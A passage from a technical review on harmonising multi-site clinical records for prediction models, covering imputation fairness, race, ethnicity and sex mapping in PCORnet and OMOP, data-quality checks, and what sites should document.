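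Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, identify three ways that such differences arise. A group may have less access to care, guidelines may steer testing towards other groups, or doctors may not look for a disease because they expect it less often in that group. The researchers also show that filling each group's gaps with that group's own average, though an obvious remedy, can make matters worse.

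Recorded data alone are not enough to determine whether it is fairer to fill a patient's missing result with the overall average or with the average for the patient's group. Suppose the records hold 900 creatinine results from group X, averaging 1.0 mg/dL, and 100 from group Y, averaging 2.0, so the overall average is 1.1. If doctors test members of Y only when they look ill, the untested members may really average 1.0. Filling their gaps with Y's average would then give them twice their true value, while the overall average would be nearly right. But if Y's results are missing because of a computer fault, the untested members may really average 2.0, and the overall average would be far too low. The recorded data are identical in both cases.

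Jeanselme and colleagues also found, in simulations and MIMIC-III data, that no method consistently reduced the gaps between groups. Even when two methods had similar overall performance, the same group could do better than others under one and worse under the other.

Studies outside medicine do not settle the question either. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) found that deleting incomplete rows or filling gaps with the most common value can give fairer results than filling gaps with values from the most similar records. It used Adult, a dataset of census records, and in some tests made gaps more likely for disadvantaged groups. Jeanselme and colleagues cite earlier work in which filling gaps with the mean was fairer than deletion. Deletion is a weak option for a hospital, which still needs predictions for patients with incomplete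 records.

Imputation models can be less accurate for some groups. *Representation Learning of Lab Values via Masked AutoEncoders* (2025) reports that a neural network for estimating missing laboratory values performed differently across racial groups, and links the difference to unequal access to care.

Researchers can also treat patients with and without a measurement as subgroups. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) does this with models that predict death in hospital from data on the first day of intensive care, using 106,488 records from 82 American hospitals. Conformal prediction turns a model's risk estimate into a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, here 90%. The set can contain death, survival, both or neither.

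A single cut-off for all patients can meet the 90% target on average but miss it for those without, say, a urine output reading. You et al. picked the measurement whose availability varied most between hospitals and set separate cut-offs for patients with and without it. The larger of the two groups' deviations from 90% fell from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points with logistic regression and from 2.9 to 1.7 with a neural network. With XGBoost it fell only from 2.9 to 2.6, which could be chance.

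The improvement mostly disappeared within individual hospitals, shrinking to about 0.5 points for logistic regression and almost nothing for the neural network. XGBoost did slightly worse than before, though again this could be chance. Pooling had let errors cancel, just as 85% coverage at one hospital and 95% at another average to 90%. A model can therefore pass a fairness check on pooled data while missing the target at every hospital.

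An average can also hide differences between outcomes. With XGBoost and separate cut-offs, the sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients but only 16.1% of those who died. Setting cut-offs by predicted risk and outcome together raised that figure to 90.8%, but the sets for 63.7% of patients then included both death and survival, which gives a doctor no prediction.

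## Mapping race, ethnicity and sex

Subgroup audits depend on race, ethnicity and sex fields that each site has mapped in its own way. Some models also use these fields as inputs, so a mapping choice can change a patient's prediction. Even if no predictions change, the choice can affect how fair the model appears.

At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity as a predictor, according to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026). Doctors have been reconsidering this practice since 2019, but removing race does not always help the patients it is meant to help. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compared two colorectal cancer risk models, one with race as an input and one without. The model without race underpredicted risk for Black participants, and adding race raised the AUROC among them. The paper suggests that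 adjusting for race can be useful when the other inputs are less reliable for some groups. Such a model would lose this correction at any site that sends race as unknown.

Sites still need to map race when a model doesn't use it as an input, because auditors need it to compare the model's performance across racial groups. The other inputs may also reveal race, since some AI models can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray.

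### Several identities in one record

PCORnet's older fields are HISPANIC, which is mostly a yes or no, and RACE, which allows one value per patient, so anyone with two or more races gets the code 06, "multiple race". Version 7.0 keeps both fields and adds eight. Seven are categories: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern or North African, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and White. The site enters Y in each one the patient chose. The eighth, RACE_ETH_MISSING, records why there is no usable answer, for example because the patient refused.

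The categories come from a federal standard that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, revised in 2024. The Congressional Research Service traces the standard to 1977, when it had four races and a separate Hispanic category, and a person of mixed background went into the group that best matched how their community saw them. A 1997 revision put more weight on people's own answers. The 2024 version combines race and ethnicity in one question, lets people choose as many answers as apply, and requires a Middle Eastern or North African category (OMB, 2024).

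PCORnet's new fields match the standard on all three points but are less detailed. The standard also calls for more specific answers, such as Chinese or Lebanese, which PCORnet sites convert to a Y in the field for the broader category. The specific answer is kept only if the site stores it in an optional RAW_ field.

Old and new formats will probably coexist for years. OMB (2026) has again postponed the deadline for agencies' action plans, this time to March 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that agencies are backing away from the new standard and that a draft rule would drop race from the 2030 census.

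OMOP has one race field and one ethnicity field, and the ethnicity field distinguishes only Hispanic from not Hispanic. OMOP does not support mixed race. If a site cannot determine a single race, it enters 0, the code for "no matching concept". The table shows the resulting records for four patients who answer the combined question.

| Patient's answer | PCORnet's new fields | PCORnet's RACE | OMOP's race field |
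|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White | Y for Black, Y for White | 06, multiple race | 0 |
| Hispanic only | Y for Hispanic | OT, other | 0 |
| Black and Hispanic | Y for Black, Y for Hispanic | 03, Black | Black |
| Refuses to answer | R in RACE_ETH_MISSING | 07, refused | 0 |

Patients with quite different answers about race can all have race code 0 in OMOP, and an audit that treats that code as missing will discard them all. A site can keep the separate answers as rows in OMOP's observation table, but an analyst who reads only the person table will not find them.

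For its older fields, PCORnet tells sites whose software lists "Hispanic" as one of the races to code a White patient as HISPANIC = OT, not N. An audit that compares patients coded Y with those coded N then has no comparison group at such a hospital, even though staff recorded an answer for everyone.

### How a regrouping changes an audit

In PCORnet's RACE field, White still includes people with origins in the Middle East or North Africa. But under version 7.0, sites should enter OT (other) in RACE when a patient's only answer to the new question is Middle Eastern or North African. A Lebanese patient who ticked "White" in 2023 and ticks only "Middle Eastern or North African" in 2026 moves from White to other. Sites keep only the most recent answer, so the patient's earlier admissions are reclassified too.

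Suppose 1,000 patients coded as White have the outcome. A model identifies 80% of the 900 with European origins (720 patients) and 50% of the 100 with Middle Eastern or North African origins (50 patients). In the audit, the combined rate is 77% (770 of 1,000), which is only 3 points below the rate for the larger group and hides the 30-point gap between the two. If the 100 patients are recoded as "other", the rate for White patients rises to 80%, although the model and its predictions are unchanged.

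Merged figures also mislead when an analyst compares hospitals. At a hospital where the two groups are equal in size, the same model would catch 65% of patients coded as White. It would look much worse there only because the mix of patients in that category is different.

### One site without ethnicity data

In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) studied acute kidney injury at six health systems that had all converted their records to PCORnet's common data model. Their counts of admissions by ethnicity show how differently sites can fill in the same field.

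| Site | Admissions | Hispanic | Not Hispanic | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153,821 | 8,531 | 144,262 | 1,028 |
| 2 | 100,819 | 11,636 | 84,958 | 4,225 |
| 3 | 86,264 | 4,284 | 81,748 | 232 |
| 4 | 57,286 | 227 | 0 | 57,062 |
| 5 | 19,542 | 889 | 18,546 | 107 |
| 6 | 88,865 | 1,001 | 81,789 | 6,075 |

At Site 4, ethnicity is unknown for 99.6% of admissions, while 227 admissions are recorded as Hispanic and none as non-Hispanic. (The published counts for that site add up to three more than its total.) Staff may fill in the field only when the answer to "Hispanic?" is yes, or the ETL may fail to convert "no". The original values would show which.

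Site 4 has 11% of all admissions, but there is no good way to use them in a pooled audit. If the analyst drops the unknowns, Site 4 contributes nobody to the non-Hispanic group and less than 1% of the Hispanic group, so the audit effectively describes only the other five sites.

Site 4 contributes 83% of the group with unknown ethnicity, so if the analyst keeps that group, its results mostly measure how well the model works at Site 4. Site 4 also had the lowest rate of kidney injury, at 10.1% of admissions compared with 14.1% to 16.0% elsewhere. A model trained on the pooled data with ethnicity as an input could therefore learn to predict lower risk for anyone whose ethnicity is unknown.

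Counting patients of unknown ethnicity as non-Hispanic would hide any failure of the model on Hispanic patients at Site 4. The non-Hispanic group is so large that a few thousand misplaced patients would barely change its figures. An accurate audit would assess each site separately and mark ethnicity as impossible to assess at Site 4.

Race has the same problem to a lesser degree. Site 1 coded 8.7% of admissions as "other", compared with 0.5% at Sites 4 and 6. The populations may differ that much, or the sites may have used different codes for patients who gave "Hispanic" as their race. Sites 1 and 2 have half of all admissions but 72% of admissions of Black patients, while Site 6 has only 362 of these. A pooled comparison of Black and White patients therefore partly reflects differences between hospitals.

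### Evidence that broad categories hide differences

In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (2023), Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues measured how merging race categories affects real predictions. They used 418,000 emergency visits by 201,000 patients at one Boston hospital, where patients could choose a broad category such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian - Chinese". The data had 26 narrow groups within four broad ones.

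The team tested five risk scores. Two were existing bedside scores based on vital signs and age. The other three were logistic regressions: one predicted hospital admission, one predicted death or transfer to intensive care, and one predicted a return visit within 72 hours. The team measured each score's AUROC, its AUPRC (a similar measure that depends more on how common the outcome is), its false alarms and its missed cases. The predictions were the same however the team grouped the patients, so the comparison isolates the effect of the grouping.

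In nine of the 12 combinations of three outcomes and four measures, the regression models' performance varied more between narrow groups within a broad category than between the four broad categories, in some cases more than twice as much. The models performed significantly worse for Brazilian patients, whom the dataset counts as White, than for White patients overall on all three outcomes. Brazilian patients were less likely to need admission, and the model missed a larger share of those who did.

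The audit's findings depended on the measure used. For hospital admission, false alarms and missed cases differed significantly within all four broad categories, but AUROC differed within only the Black category. Much of the variation came from differences in how common the outcome was, which change how many patients score above a fixed cut-off but not necessarily how they are ranked.

Small groups give noisier results, which could make narrow groups look more varied than they are. Movva and colleagues checked this by shrinking the broad groups to the average size of the narrow ones, and the broad groups still differed less than the narrow groups did. Group size also did not predict the model's performance on admission or critical illness. However, the data came from a single emergency department, and 92% of White patients and 83% of Black patients gave only a broad category, so the study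 had no finer detail for most patients.

### Wrong entries

An audit also gives wrong results when the recorded group differs from the one the patient would choose. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison of EHR entries with patients' own answers. The EHR listed 70.9% of Black patients as Black and 83.8% of Hispanic patients as Hispanic. Few patients were wrongly listed as Black, as the entries were correct for 98.8% of those who were not.

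Misrecorded race can hide part of a model's performance gap in an audit. In the earlier example, suppose the 100 patients with the outcome whom the model serves badly are Black, and the other 900 are not. Based on the figures for Black patients, the EHR would list about 71 of the 100 as Black, along with 11 of the 900. The model would catch 54% of the patients listed as Black and 79% of everyone else, so the gap would appear to be 25 points when it is really 30.

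That calculation assumes that recording errors are unrelated to the model's errors, in which case they shrink the measured gap. If staff tend to guess the race of patients who arrive too ill to answer, the recorded group could contain mostly easier or mostly harder cases, and the measured gap could be too large or too small.

Errors in recorded race and ethnicity are most common in the smallest groups. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* linked the records of 5.86 million American primary care patients to their answers in census surveys. Race and ethnicity were missing from the EHR for 19.3% of patients and disagreed with the census for 8.0%. Disagreement was lowest for White, Black and Asian patients, and highest for American Indian, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients. The missing and mismatched data affected the estimated differences between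 groups for all 50 health outcomes studied, and changed the estimated rate of type 2 diabetes among Pacific Islanders by 24%.

Offering more categories may increase mismatches between recorded and reported race and ethnicity. Gary Freed and colleagues asked the parents of 4,333 children at three Michigan health systems for their child's race and ethnicity and compared the answers with the records. According to Healio's *Up to 1 in 5 children have the wrong race listed* (2024), as many as one record in five had the wrong race. HealthDay's *Errors in Racial Data Likely in Electronic Medical Records* (2024) reports that disagreement rose with the number of options. A hospital that adopts the 2024 categories without asking its patients again could therefore end up with finer but less accurate groups.

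### Late entries

Even a correct race entry can arrive too late for an audit. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) used time-stamped records of 5.3 million adults from more than 1,000 American primary care practices, with clinical data in OMOP format and race mapped to the 1997 federal categories. Race reached the database late for 73% of patients, and at least 60 days late for more than half of all patients.

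The team then repeated one assessment as the race data filled in. They kept the same 1.8 million patients and their health outcomes from the first quarter of 2018, and changed only how many patients had a known race, which rose from 59% at the end of the quarter to nearly 100% three years later. In the early assessment, the rates for each racial group were off by 2.15 percentage points on average. It underestimated the share of Hispanic patients who had a haemoglobin A1c test by 5.56 points. In Arkansas, it showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, when the real difference was more than 5 points.

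Most early rates were too low because patients with late entries were older, visited more often and were less healthy. At individual practices most errors were small, but 13% of the estimates were off by more than 10 points. Delays were also strongly linked to a practice's EHR software, so a multi-site audit can lose patients for reasons unrelated to the patients themselves.

Estimating race from a patient's name and address did little to fix this. The method estimates each patient's probability of belonging to each group and uses these probabilities as weights when calculating the groups' rates. Its AUROC was 0.94 for identifying Hispanic patients but 0.68 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and the resulting rates were often too high for minority groups.

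Gosciak and colleagues and the census comparison both measured rates of illness and testing, and neither evaluated a prediction model. The same arithmetic applies to the share of cases a model catches in each group, which is also a rate, but the size of the errors for a particular model is unknown. Excluding patients without a recorded race also changes the cohort. A later section covers subgroup results across 64 COVID-19 cohorts.

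### Sex

Sex is the most complete of the three fields, though a complete field can still mix several meanings. The six sites in Song's study recorded male or female for all but two of more than 500,000 admissions.

PCORnet defines SEX as sex assigned at birth but tells sites to use the most recent value in the record. It allows OT (other) for people undergoing gender reassignment and requires it when the source has "X". Gender identity has a separate, optional field. Depending on how each hospital's software and ETL work, the same transgender woman could be recorded as M at one site, F at a second and OT at a third. OMOP's field is named "gender" but is meant for sex at birth.

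The sex recorded for a patient can change a model's inputs considerably. The 2021 CKD-EPI equation, a standard American formula, estimates kidney function from creatinine, age and sex. For a 60-year-old with a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, it gives about 64 if the record has F and about 86 if it has M. Doctors usually consider anything below 60 a possible sign of kidney disease, so the first result looks borderline and the second healthy. The equation has no value for OT (other). If analysts code female as 1 and everything else as 0, all patients with OT will be treated as men without any warning, including in an audit by sex that uses the same coding.

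### Merging small groups

Analysts have a good statistical reason to merge small groups, since estimates of a model's performance in them are imprecise. If ten patients in a group have the outcome and the model catches five, its estimated sensitivity is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. In the Boston data, Korean patients made 774 visits. If about 3% of these led to a return visit, as in the whole dataset, the researchers had about 23 return visits for judging the model. Small counts can also identify people, and Movva and colleagues left out diagnosis codes that appeared fewer than ten times in a group. If every site in a network applies such a rule before sending its counts, a group can disappear from the results even when it has many members across the network.

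The objection to merging groups is that it protects the estimate by changing whom it describes. Gosciak and colleagues combined Asian and Pacific Islander patients when they calculated rates, and Asian patients made up about 84% of the combined group. The combined rates therefore provide little information about Pacific Islanders, one of the groups with the least reliable records. The group's makeup also changes over time, because race was recorded sooner for Pacific Islanders than for Asian patients.

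Sites could resolve much of this dispute by storing the narrow categories and leaving the merging to each analysis, because analysts can combine "Chinese" and "Korean" later but cannot recover them from "Asian". There would still be disagreement about how to report small groups, and each of the available methods has drawbacks.

Confidence intervals show how uncertain each figure is. Movva and colleagues calculated theirs by repeating the split between training and test data 1,000 times. The intervals don't understate the uncertainty, but they are often too wide to support a decision.

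*Correction for multiple tests* reduces false alarms. Testing 26 groups on 12 combinations of outcome and measure takes 312 comparisons, and about 16 would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which the Boston team used, divides the 5% by the number of tests. But this makes real harm in a small group harder to detect. Even a single uncorrected test could miss it, since a model that catches 77% of cases will catch five or fewer out of ten about 6% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold. For such a group, an auditor should not take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference".

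*Partial pooling* takes a weighted average of the narrow and merged estimates. The group's own figure gets a weight of n/(n + k), where n is its number of cases and k is larger when groups tend to be alike. With k = 40 and an overall figure of 77%, a group with 5 of 10 cases caught gets an estimate of 72%, and a group with 50 of 100 gets 58%. Pooling makes the estimates more stable, but it moves the worst results in the smallest groups towards the average, so an audit should also print the raw counts.

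Adding up counts across sites makes small groups larger without merging them with others. This works only if sites assign people to groups in the same way. If one site codes Pacific Islanders as Asian and another codes them as "other", the total will be wrong however many patients it contains.

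## Checking and documenting the converted data

When records stay at each site, a network can't spot a hospital's incorrect measurement units by comparing sites in a pooled table, so it has every site run the same automatic checks on its converted tables. These checks are good at finding broken tables and empty fields, though they often pass data that are complete but wrong.

### PCORnet's quarterly curation

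*Assessing and improving research readiness in PCORnet®* (Marsolo, Qualls and colleagues, 2025) describes the network's routine for checking data, which PCORnet calls "data curation". Once a quarter, each site refreshes its tables with newer records, then runs a query package from the coordinating centre on the past ten years of data. The package produces hundreds of tables of counts and summary statistics, and a report of the checks the site passed and failed. The site then fills in a survey about its ETL, covering its source systems, where its data came from and what it has done about failed checks.

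Each check is either required or investigative. A site must fix every failed required check before the network uses its data in any query. A site with a failed investigative check, which PCORnet calls an exception, can keep taking part, but it must explain the failure and plan a repair if one is possible. PCORnet introduced this split after its first round of curation, according to *Evaluating Foundational Data Quality in the National Patient-Centered Clinical Research Network (PCORnet®)*.

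Version 20 of the checks took effect in July 2026 and has 45 active checks of four kinds. The last column gives an example of a condition that causes a site to fail.

| Kind | What it tests | Active | Required | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Whether the data fit PCORnet's format | 22 | 18 | More than 5% of codes have the wrong length or content |
| Plausibility | Whether the values make sense | 6 | 0 | More than 5% of patients have illogical dates, such as care before birth |
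| Completeness | Whether values are present where PCORnet expects them | 14 | 2 | Fewer than 80% of quantitative laboratory results have a unit |
| Persistence | Whether records vanish between refreshes | 3 | 0 | A table has lost more than 5% of its patients or records |

Nearly all the required checks therefore concern format. The two exceptions each require at least half of the patients with encounters to have a certain type of record, diagnosis in one check and procedure in the other. The persistence checks detect only decreases, so a site that suddenly maps two million old creatinine results will pass them, even though a model that uses creatinine now has data it previously lacked.

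### Five years of results

Marsolo and colleagues followed 51 sites from October 2019 to October 2024. Sites improved most on mapping. The share of sites with an exception for laboratory units fell from 54% to about 6%, and the share with one for RxNorm mapping fell from 16% to about 8%. The median number of investigative exceptions per site fell from around six to four, while the number of laboratory results roughly doubled to 15.1 billion.

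Sites can solve these problems by editing their ETL or mapping tables. They also had a financial reason to do so, because the checks they worked on most tend to be tied to milestones in their funding contracts. However, the unit check tests only whether the unit field is filled in, not whether the unit is right.

Most plausibility exceptions persisted at the same sites. They usually originate in the source systems. For example, some billing systems record a procedure on a date outside the stay it belongs to, and no mapping table can recover the true date. The main change was in a check for months with unusually few records, which 42% of sites failed at the start and about 30% at the end.

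Persistence exceptions were also about as common at the end as at the beginning, but they occurred at different sites. A site might lose a data feed, change its ETL or assign ICD-10 codes in a new way. Anyone who trains a model on one refresh and tests it on a later one should therefore compare the two refreshes first, including at sites that have been reliable for years.

PCORnet added several of its data checks after problems came up in studies. In a study of antibiotics in children, important drugs seemed to be missing because of the way sites had mapped them to RxNorm, so the network added its check on drug codes. It added the monthly volume check after one site dropped a whole quarter of records from a study extract. The coordinating centre gives priority to faults that affect many kinds of study, so a fault that matters only to one model will probably never get its own check.

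### What a pass does not prove

A site passes the laboratory checks if at least 80% of its records have a LOINC code and a usable result, and at least 80% of the quantitative results with a LOINC code also have a unit. If a site has only quantitative results and just meets both thresholds, 64% of them (80% of 80%) have both a code and a unit.

Missing units can all belong to one test. Suppose creatinine makes up 4% of a site's quantitative results. If every creatinine result lacks a unit and every other result has one, the site scores 96% for unit completeness and passes easily, but a kidney-injury model has no reliable creatinine values.

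The drug check has the same weakness. It requires 80% of prescriptions to have an RxNorm code that specifies the ingredient, strength and dose form. Hospital A can send the generic code for azithromycin tablets and Hospital B the branded one, and both will score 100% even though they share no azithromycin codes. Laboratory tests can differ too, since the creatinine codes 2160-0 (mg/dL) and 14682-9 (µmol/L) both count as complete.

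PCORnet once had checks that came closer to testing whether laboratory data were right. One flagged a site if its median result for a selected test was a statistical or clinical outlier, which would have caught a median creatinine of 80 mg/dL. Another flagged selected tests if more than 5% of the results lacked the appropriate specimen source. PCORnet lists both as deprecated in version 20, and both were already missing from version 17 (PCORnet, 2025). A third deprecated check covered the share of patients who had selected tests.

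Version 20 also dropped the check that 80% of quantitative results come with a full normal range. That check was still active in the version 19 list (PCORnet, 2025). Normal ranges help find unit errors. If a creatinine result labelled mg/dL has a normal range of 60 to 110, the label is almost certainly wrong.

In addition to these checks, PCORnet recommends that each study run its own queries to find out whether the variables it needs are available and complete for its patients. Razzaghi and Bailey (2026), in *Beyond Missingness*, also separate general checks from study-specific ones, and they offer a set of tools, SQUBA, for study-specific checks. They rate PCORnet's curation and the main OMOP tool at 1 for handling study cohorts, and SQUBA at 3. Developers tend to score their own tools well, but these ratings fit the fact that the other two test a whole database. A hospital can have creatinine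 results for most of its patients but lack them for the few hundred in a particular study.

### How OMOP sites check their data

Most OMOP sites use the Data Quality Dashboard, a free OHDSI tool. It applies 20 types of check, such as "the share of records with a value below the lowest plausible one", to each relevant table, field and concept. This produces more than 3,300 separate checks, according to *Failure Thresholds and How to Change Them* (Blacketer, 2026).

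Some of these checks cover what PCORnet's list no longer does. According to the dashboard's documentation, physicians set limits on biologically plausible values for particular pairs of tests and units, such as calcium in mg/dL. Such a limit for creatinine would flag Hospital B's 124 mg/dL. Limits on weight would miss most mix-ups of pounds and kilograms, because the plausible ranges overlap.

The dashboard also reports unmapped codes as a share of all codes and as a share of all records, and the two figures can differ widely. Suppose a laboratory has mapped all of its 1,000 local codes except the one for creatinine, which accounts for 4% of its records. Only 0.1% of its codes are unmapped, but 4% of its records are. Another laboratory may have 300 unmapped codes that are rare and account for 1% of its records. It has a much larger share of unmapped codes but a smaller share of unmapped records,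 and it is the safer source for a kidney model because its creatinine results are mapped.

OHDSI divides the checks by severity into fatal, convention and characterization. Fatal checks concern the structure of the database and should never fail. Convention checks cover areas such as mapping to standard concepts, where some failure is unavoidable. Characterization checks describe the source data and have thresholds that sites will usually need to adjust.

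Each site can change the threshold of any check or switch the check off. A threshold of 100 lets a check pass even if every record violates it. Sites have good reason to adjust the checks, since a children's hospital and a cancer registry should not have to meet the same expectations, but this means that databases that pass the dashboard can be very different. An analyst should ask for the control files along with the results, because they include a notes field where the site can explain why it changed a threshold.

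Marsolo and colleagues, who work on PCORnet's curation, call OHDSI's approach "self-attesting" because no central body decides whether a site has passed. They place PCORnet between this and earlier versions of Sentinel, where a central team reviewed each site's results and told it what to fix. The description fits OHDSI as a whole but not every network that uses OMOP. In EHDEN, a European network, a committee reviewed each partner's mappings and final dashboard results. *Advancing Real-World Evidence Through a Federated Health Data Network (EHDEN)* reports that partners ran the dashboard a median of three times, starting with the default thresholds and adjusting them in later runs. Slides from a December 2025 OHDSI presentation describe a central programme in another network that applies about 350 checks at every refresh, including checks for unmapped concepts.

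Rerunning the dashboard improves a conversion. In *Evaluating the impact of OMOP-CDM on data quality insight generation*, a team converting respiratory records traced each failure to its cause, corrected the ETL and ran the checks again. This resolved plausibility and conformance failures, but most completeness failures remained because the source had no data to fill the gaps. In PCORnet, plausibility failures were the most persistent. The difference suggests that whether a site can fix a failure depends less on the kind of check than on where the fault began, since a site can correct errors introduced by its own ETL.

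### Ninety million missing rows

Checks on a finished database cannot examine rows that never reached it. Corewell Health, an American health system, had assumed that its OMOP database was correct because neither the dashboard nor Achilles, an OHDSI tool that summarises distributions, raised a warning. Carlson (2026), in *Extending the OMOP Lifecycle*, reports that about 90.4 million rows were missing, affecting some 2.8 million patients.

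OMOP assigns each code to a table by its meaning, so some diagnosis codes, such as Z01.818, belong outside the condition table. Corewell's ETL used inner joins, which keep only rows with a match on both sides. Diagnosis codes that weren't conditions had no match, so the program dropped them instead of sending them to another table. The database therefore lost 9.6 million ICD-10 diagnosis rows that belonged in the observation table. The largest loss was 68.5 million rows of SNOMED CT observations that belonged in the procedure table.

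The dashboard's count of unmapped codes could not reveal the loss because it includes only rows with the code 0, and the lost rows were no longer in the data. PCORnet's persistence checks would also miss a fault like this if it had been present since the first refresh.

Corewell found the rows by testing results instead of tables, which OHDSI's *How AI Helped Us Learn What We Didn’t Know* (2026) calls "downstream validation". An AI coding agent received written specifications of 105 past projects and wrote its own queries on the hospital's source tables, without access to the analysts' queries. The team could compare results for 76 projects, and the agent's queries passed the patient-level comparison with the analysts' results in all of them. For some kinds of data, though, the OMOP tables returned nothing. The agent traced the differences to the joins, and the team added six programs to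 send misplaced codes to the right tables and created or corrected about 50 mapping files.

This is one health system's account of its own repair, and it does not show how the missing rows affected any model. The method also treats the analysts' past results as correct, so it would miss any error the analysts had also made. But any site can repeat it on a small scale with little effort. Before training, the site counts the patients who have each important diagnosis, drug and test in both the source system and the converted tables, and investigates any gap.

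### From OMOP tables to training data

Clean OMOP tables still need a lot of processing before a model can use them, and this second conversion can also lose data. *The CRITICAL Records Integrated Standardization Pipeline (CRISP)* (Luo and Li, 2025) describes a pipeline that prepares the CRITICAL dataset, which holds 1.95 billion OMOP records from 371,365 patients at four American institutions.

| Stage | What CRISP does | What a model could lose |
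|---|---|---|
| 1. Explore | Counts rows and gaps, and flags columns that are over 95% empty for removal | A field that only one small site fills in |
| 2. Clean | Deletes duplicates, impossible dates and rows with no concept or the code 0 | Every result of a test that one site never mapped |
| 3. Map | Translates more than 25,000 codes in four tables to SNOMED CT and removes the resulting duplicates | Detail that only the original codes held |
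| 4. Standardise | Deletes extreme measurements, converts units and joins visits within two hours of each other | The most abnormal results of the sickest patients |
| 5. Extract | Groups records by patient, finds intensive-care stays and creates outcome labels | Stays that a site recorded under an unexpected code |

Deleting unmapped rows removes roughly 2% to 5% of records, but the loss could be uneven across sites. If the four sites were equal in size, an overall loss of 5% could mean that one site lost 20% of its records and the others none. The deletion also comes before the mapping stage, so it removes records whose codes the analyst could have mapped.

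The order of steps within the fourth stage creates another risk, because CRISP removes measurements below the 1st and above the 99th percentile before converting units. Suppose one site supplies 0.8% of the creatinine results and reports them in µmol/L, while the others use mg/dL. Unless CRISP calculates percentiles separately for each unit, all of that site's results fall in the top 1% and are deleted as outliers.

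CRISP makes it possible to find such losses because it logs every mapping, conversion and deletion. It also archives the deleted records so that researchers can restore them. Analysts should break the logs down by site before relying on the totals.

Luo and Li also trained seven kinds of model on the processed data. The best AUROC was 0.835 for death in hospital within 30 days and 0.755 for readmission. They did not train the same models without the mapping stage, so other researchers can use the scores as a baseline, but the scores don't measure what the mapping contributed.

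### Four checks to run before training

General checks examine each site separately, so they can miss differences between sites that affect a model. Four comparisons between sites catch most of these differences. The table shows results for two imaginary hospitals.

| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Code frequencies by site | A has 600 azithromycin orders under 308460, and B has 580 under 18631 | The hospitals code drugs at different levels |
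| Variables empty at one site | 91% of patients at A have a creatinine result, and nobody at B does | B has not mapped the test |
| Value distributions by site | Median haemoglobin is 13.4 g/dL at A and 134 g/dL at B | B's values are really in grams per litre |
| A classifier that guesses the site | It tells A's patients from B's with an AUROC of 0.99 | At least one input gives the hospital away |

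The first three need only counts and percentiles, so a network can run them without moving any patient records. The classifier needs either patient-level rows from both sites in one place or federated training. All four should cover the study's own patients, not the whole database.

*Beyond Missingness*, which compares sites' records of patients with sickle cell disease, describes a real case of a nearly empty variable. Site K recorded everything well except transcranial Doppler, an ultrasound scan of blood flow in the brain, probably because of a fault in extracting procedure data. The records of the drug hydroxyurea are harder to interpret. At two sites, about 11% of patients had a record of it, compared with 42% and 52% at two others. Doctors may prescribe it at such different rates, or some sites may be failing to capture it, and only someone at the site can find out which.

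Value distributions differ between datasets so often that statistical significance is not a useful sign of a conversion error. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three intensive-care datasets in pairs and found that, depending on the pair, 18 to 29 of the 48 variables differed significantly in their mean, variance, minimum and maximum. It is more useful to look for differences that a conversion error would explain, such as medians that differ by a factor of 10 or 88.4.

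The classifier, which *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* calls a "membership model", works like the one Shi and colleagues used to check their cataract mapping. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that the hospitals' patients look alike, but hospitals rarely come close to it. In *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, such classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.94 using at most 20 clinical variables, even though the hospitals' data were already in one shared database, eICU.

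A high AUROC alone is therefore no reason to reject a site. The analyst should check which inputs the classifier relies on most. If it relies on whether creatinine is missing, the cause is probably a mapping fault, which the analyst can fix before retraining the classifier. If it relies on age, one hospital may treat older patients. A low AUROC doesn't prove that the mapping is good either, since a mapping that destroys information also makes sites look alike.

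### What to document

A reader who wants to reuse a model, or to work out why it fails somewhere, needs to know how each site converted its data. For creatinine, a useful record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Mapping table, with its version | CREAT → 2160-0, mapping file 12, vocabulary release of February 2026 |
| Unmapped share, by site | Hospital A 0.5% of laboratory records, Hospital B 11% |
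| Unit conversions | µmol/L divided by 88.4 |
| Imputation rules | Hospital B's missing units inferred from the values, for 3% of results |
| Deletions | Results above 30 mg/dL, 212 rows at A and 9 at B |
| Changed thresholds | Limit for unmapped units raised from 5% to 15% at B, with the reason |

The vocabulary version matters because each release changes some mappings. A 2025 symposium report on OHDSI's website describes a project that received OMOP data from sites using different versions and had to update concepts and move records to other tables before combining the data. Some sites had also left out the identifiers of their original codes, which an analyst needs to redo a mapping.

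Sites need to document their imputation rules because an imputed value looks like a measured one. Marsolo and colleagues give the example of a site that has imputed half of its laboratory units. A study of laboratory values might want to exclude that site, while a study that needs only diagnoses could use its data without concern. Researchers can make that choice only if the site has recorded the imputation.

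Guidance on what to publish comes from TRIPOD-Cluster, a checklist of 19 items for prediction models that use data from several hospitals or studies. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, explain each item. Those that bear on harmonisation ask authors to:

- describe how they prepared the data, including cleaning, harmonisation, linkage and quality checks (item 7a)
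- define the outcome and the predictors, with any differences between sites and any attempt to reconcile them (6a and 6b)
- identify differences in definition or measurement between the data used to build a model and the data used to test it (7c)
- explain how they handled missing data, including a predictor that is absent from a whole site (7d)
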